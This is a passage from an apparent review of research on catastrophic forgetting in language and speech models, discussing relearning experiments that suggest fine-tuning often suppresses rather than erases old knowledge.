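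Networks that had rarely counted b in pre-training took this shortcut, and their answers for a became wrong. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the correct count of a but damaged the new task. Retraining brought back the ability to count a in about 3,000 steps, while a comparison network pre-trained to count b needed 4,500 steps to learn it. When b had been common in pre-training, recovery took 100 to 1,000 steps. Jain, Kirk and colleagues call the shortcut a wrapper around the old ability.

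This setting makes the original ability likely to survive, because a network that counts *a* and adds one still needs to count *a*. A second experiment, less open to that objection, trained small models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. Before retraining, two of the fine-tuned models and a control that had never seen twists each put twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned models had reached 56% and 44%, and the control 31%. By 3,000 steps the advantage had disappeared. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 16 stories. The loss curves are clearer evidence, because within 300 steps the fine-tuned models reached a lower loss than the controls ever did.

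Retraining could in principle teach a model the forgotten material again rather than recover it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ruled this out in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* by retraining on one set of facts and testing on another. They trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. When they fine-tuned it again on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps and ended at about 20%.

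Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model at various points, retrained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and 96% for the final one. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept them in its weights. The comparison with copies that were not retrained understates the gap, because the retrained copies had to give the whole answer and the others only its first token. They call this apparent loss of knowledge spurious forgetting. Freezing the lowest layers during fine-tuning raised accuracy on old tasks from 11% to 44%, twice what other methods achieved without stored data.

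Studies with stricter controls find smaller savings. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught a model with 1.5 billion weights invented facts, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. A control version saw the same names and answers equally often but never together as a fact, and a third version learned a wrong answer. After fine-tuning on a stream of other new facts, the version that had known the fact relearned it about 0.7 updates sooner than the control, or 18% of the roughly four updates a new fact needed. The version with the wrong answer had no advantage over the control, so the savings came from the fact and not from familiar names or question formats.

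The model had only partly forgotten these facts when relearning began. A harsher treatment made the versions almost indistinguishable, but only by wrecking the model. The savings in relearning stayed about the same as forgetting increased and then decreased, so the test score was a poor measure of how much knowledge remained.

In the speech experiment, the network seemed to have forgotten German completely. Within 4,000 updates on French, its accuracy on German had dropped to 25.9%, about what it scored on scrambled audio. But it relearned German to 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a network trained only on French, and in 12.8% fewer than one trained on English and then French. Most of the saving therefore came from its earlier training on German. The saving shrank most when Plantinga and colleagues replaced the network's earliest layers with those of a French-only network.

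A saving of 14% or 18% shows that a trace survived, but it is far below the 96% that Zheng and colleagues recovered. The percentages measure different things, since a model can store a fact completely and still need several updates to produce it. The amount of overwriting probably differs too, because the speech network replaced one language with another.

### Forgetting that reverses itself

Palit and colleagues separated suppression from erasure within a single training run. They pre-trained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B. Each group's hometowns, employers and other details came from its own list. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose details all came from B's list. The model's recall of facts about A collapsed before it had learned the new facts. Recall partly returned as the model learned them, although A never reappeared in the data. It then declined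 slowly.

The invented scores below show what happens to one old question whose correct answer is Boston. Boston and Chicago are on A's list, and Paris is on B's.

| | Boston | Chicago | Paris | Answer | Answer without the shared shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5 | 3 | 1 | Boston | Boston |
| Collapse | 5 | 3 | 7 | Paris | Boston |
| After long training | 2.5 | 3 | 7 | Paris | Chicago |

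In the collapse, fine-tuning raises the score of every answer on B's list by 6 for all old questions. The model still ranks Boston above Chicago, so subtracting the shared shift restores the right answer. In the last row, the model has also stopped scoring Boston above Chicago, so subtracting the shift doesn't restore the right answer. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change from their transformer's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

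Recovery depends on a normalisation layer, which rescales each internal state to a fixed length. A large shared shift leaves less of that length for the part that identifies each fact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift hurts recall of them too, so training shrinks it. Higher learning rates deepened the collapse, so some of the extra forgetting they cause is suppression.

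Palit and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo 2, a pre-trained model with 1 billion weights. The model recovered old facts when the new facts were arbitrary, such as employers assigned at random to invented people. It never recovered them when the new facts were the makers of real products, because the kind of product hints at the maker, so the shared shift stayed useful. Removing the strongest single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction did nothing. The researchers expect recovery to be weaker on real data, and they tested only one pre-trained model.

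### What suppression means for the three claims

The claim that old knowledge misleads a model can still hold if that knowledge is only suppressed, because the model only has to stop acting on it. In the experiment with real products, the shift that helped the model learn the new facts also suppressed the old ones. But at equal accuracy on the new facts, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited one, so much of the suppression was unnecessary for learning. The old facts did not contradict the new ones, so the experiment cannot show whether suppressing misleading knowledge would help.

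Forgetting can free capacity for new learning only if it erases the old knowledge. The model that learned about 20,000 new people still stored 96% of the tested facts about the old ones, so it had freed very little capacity. In experiments by Xing and colleagues, forgotten image classes came back without retraining, which also suggests that little was erased. Capacity can still matter in small models with very long pre-training. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-weight model on English and Spanish together until it stopped improving, and it could not reach a low loss on both. When such a model learns Spanish and loses English, suppression alone is unlikely to explain the forgetting, although nobody probed or retrained the model to check.

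These tests measure what the weights store, not how easily they learn, so they cannot show whether long training leaves weights hard to change. In the speech experiment, though, traces of German did not hold the network back when it learned French. It reached 80% accuracy in 30% fewer steps than a network that started from random weights, and after equal total training the two scored 93.6% and 93.7%. However, Rofin and colleagues link easily damaged weights to a falling learning rate, which these networks did not use.

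The same tests would help explain the gains from Learning With Forgetting. Researchers could retrain the finished model on half of the dentistry questions it had unlearned and test it on the other half, as Zheng and colleagues did with their invented people. If most of the accuracy on the held-out half came back, freed capacity could not explain the gain on the target task.
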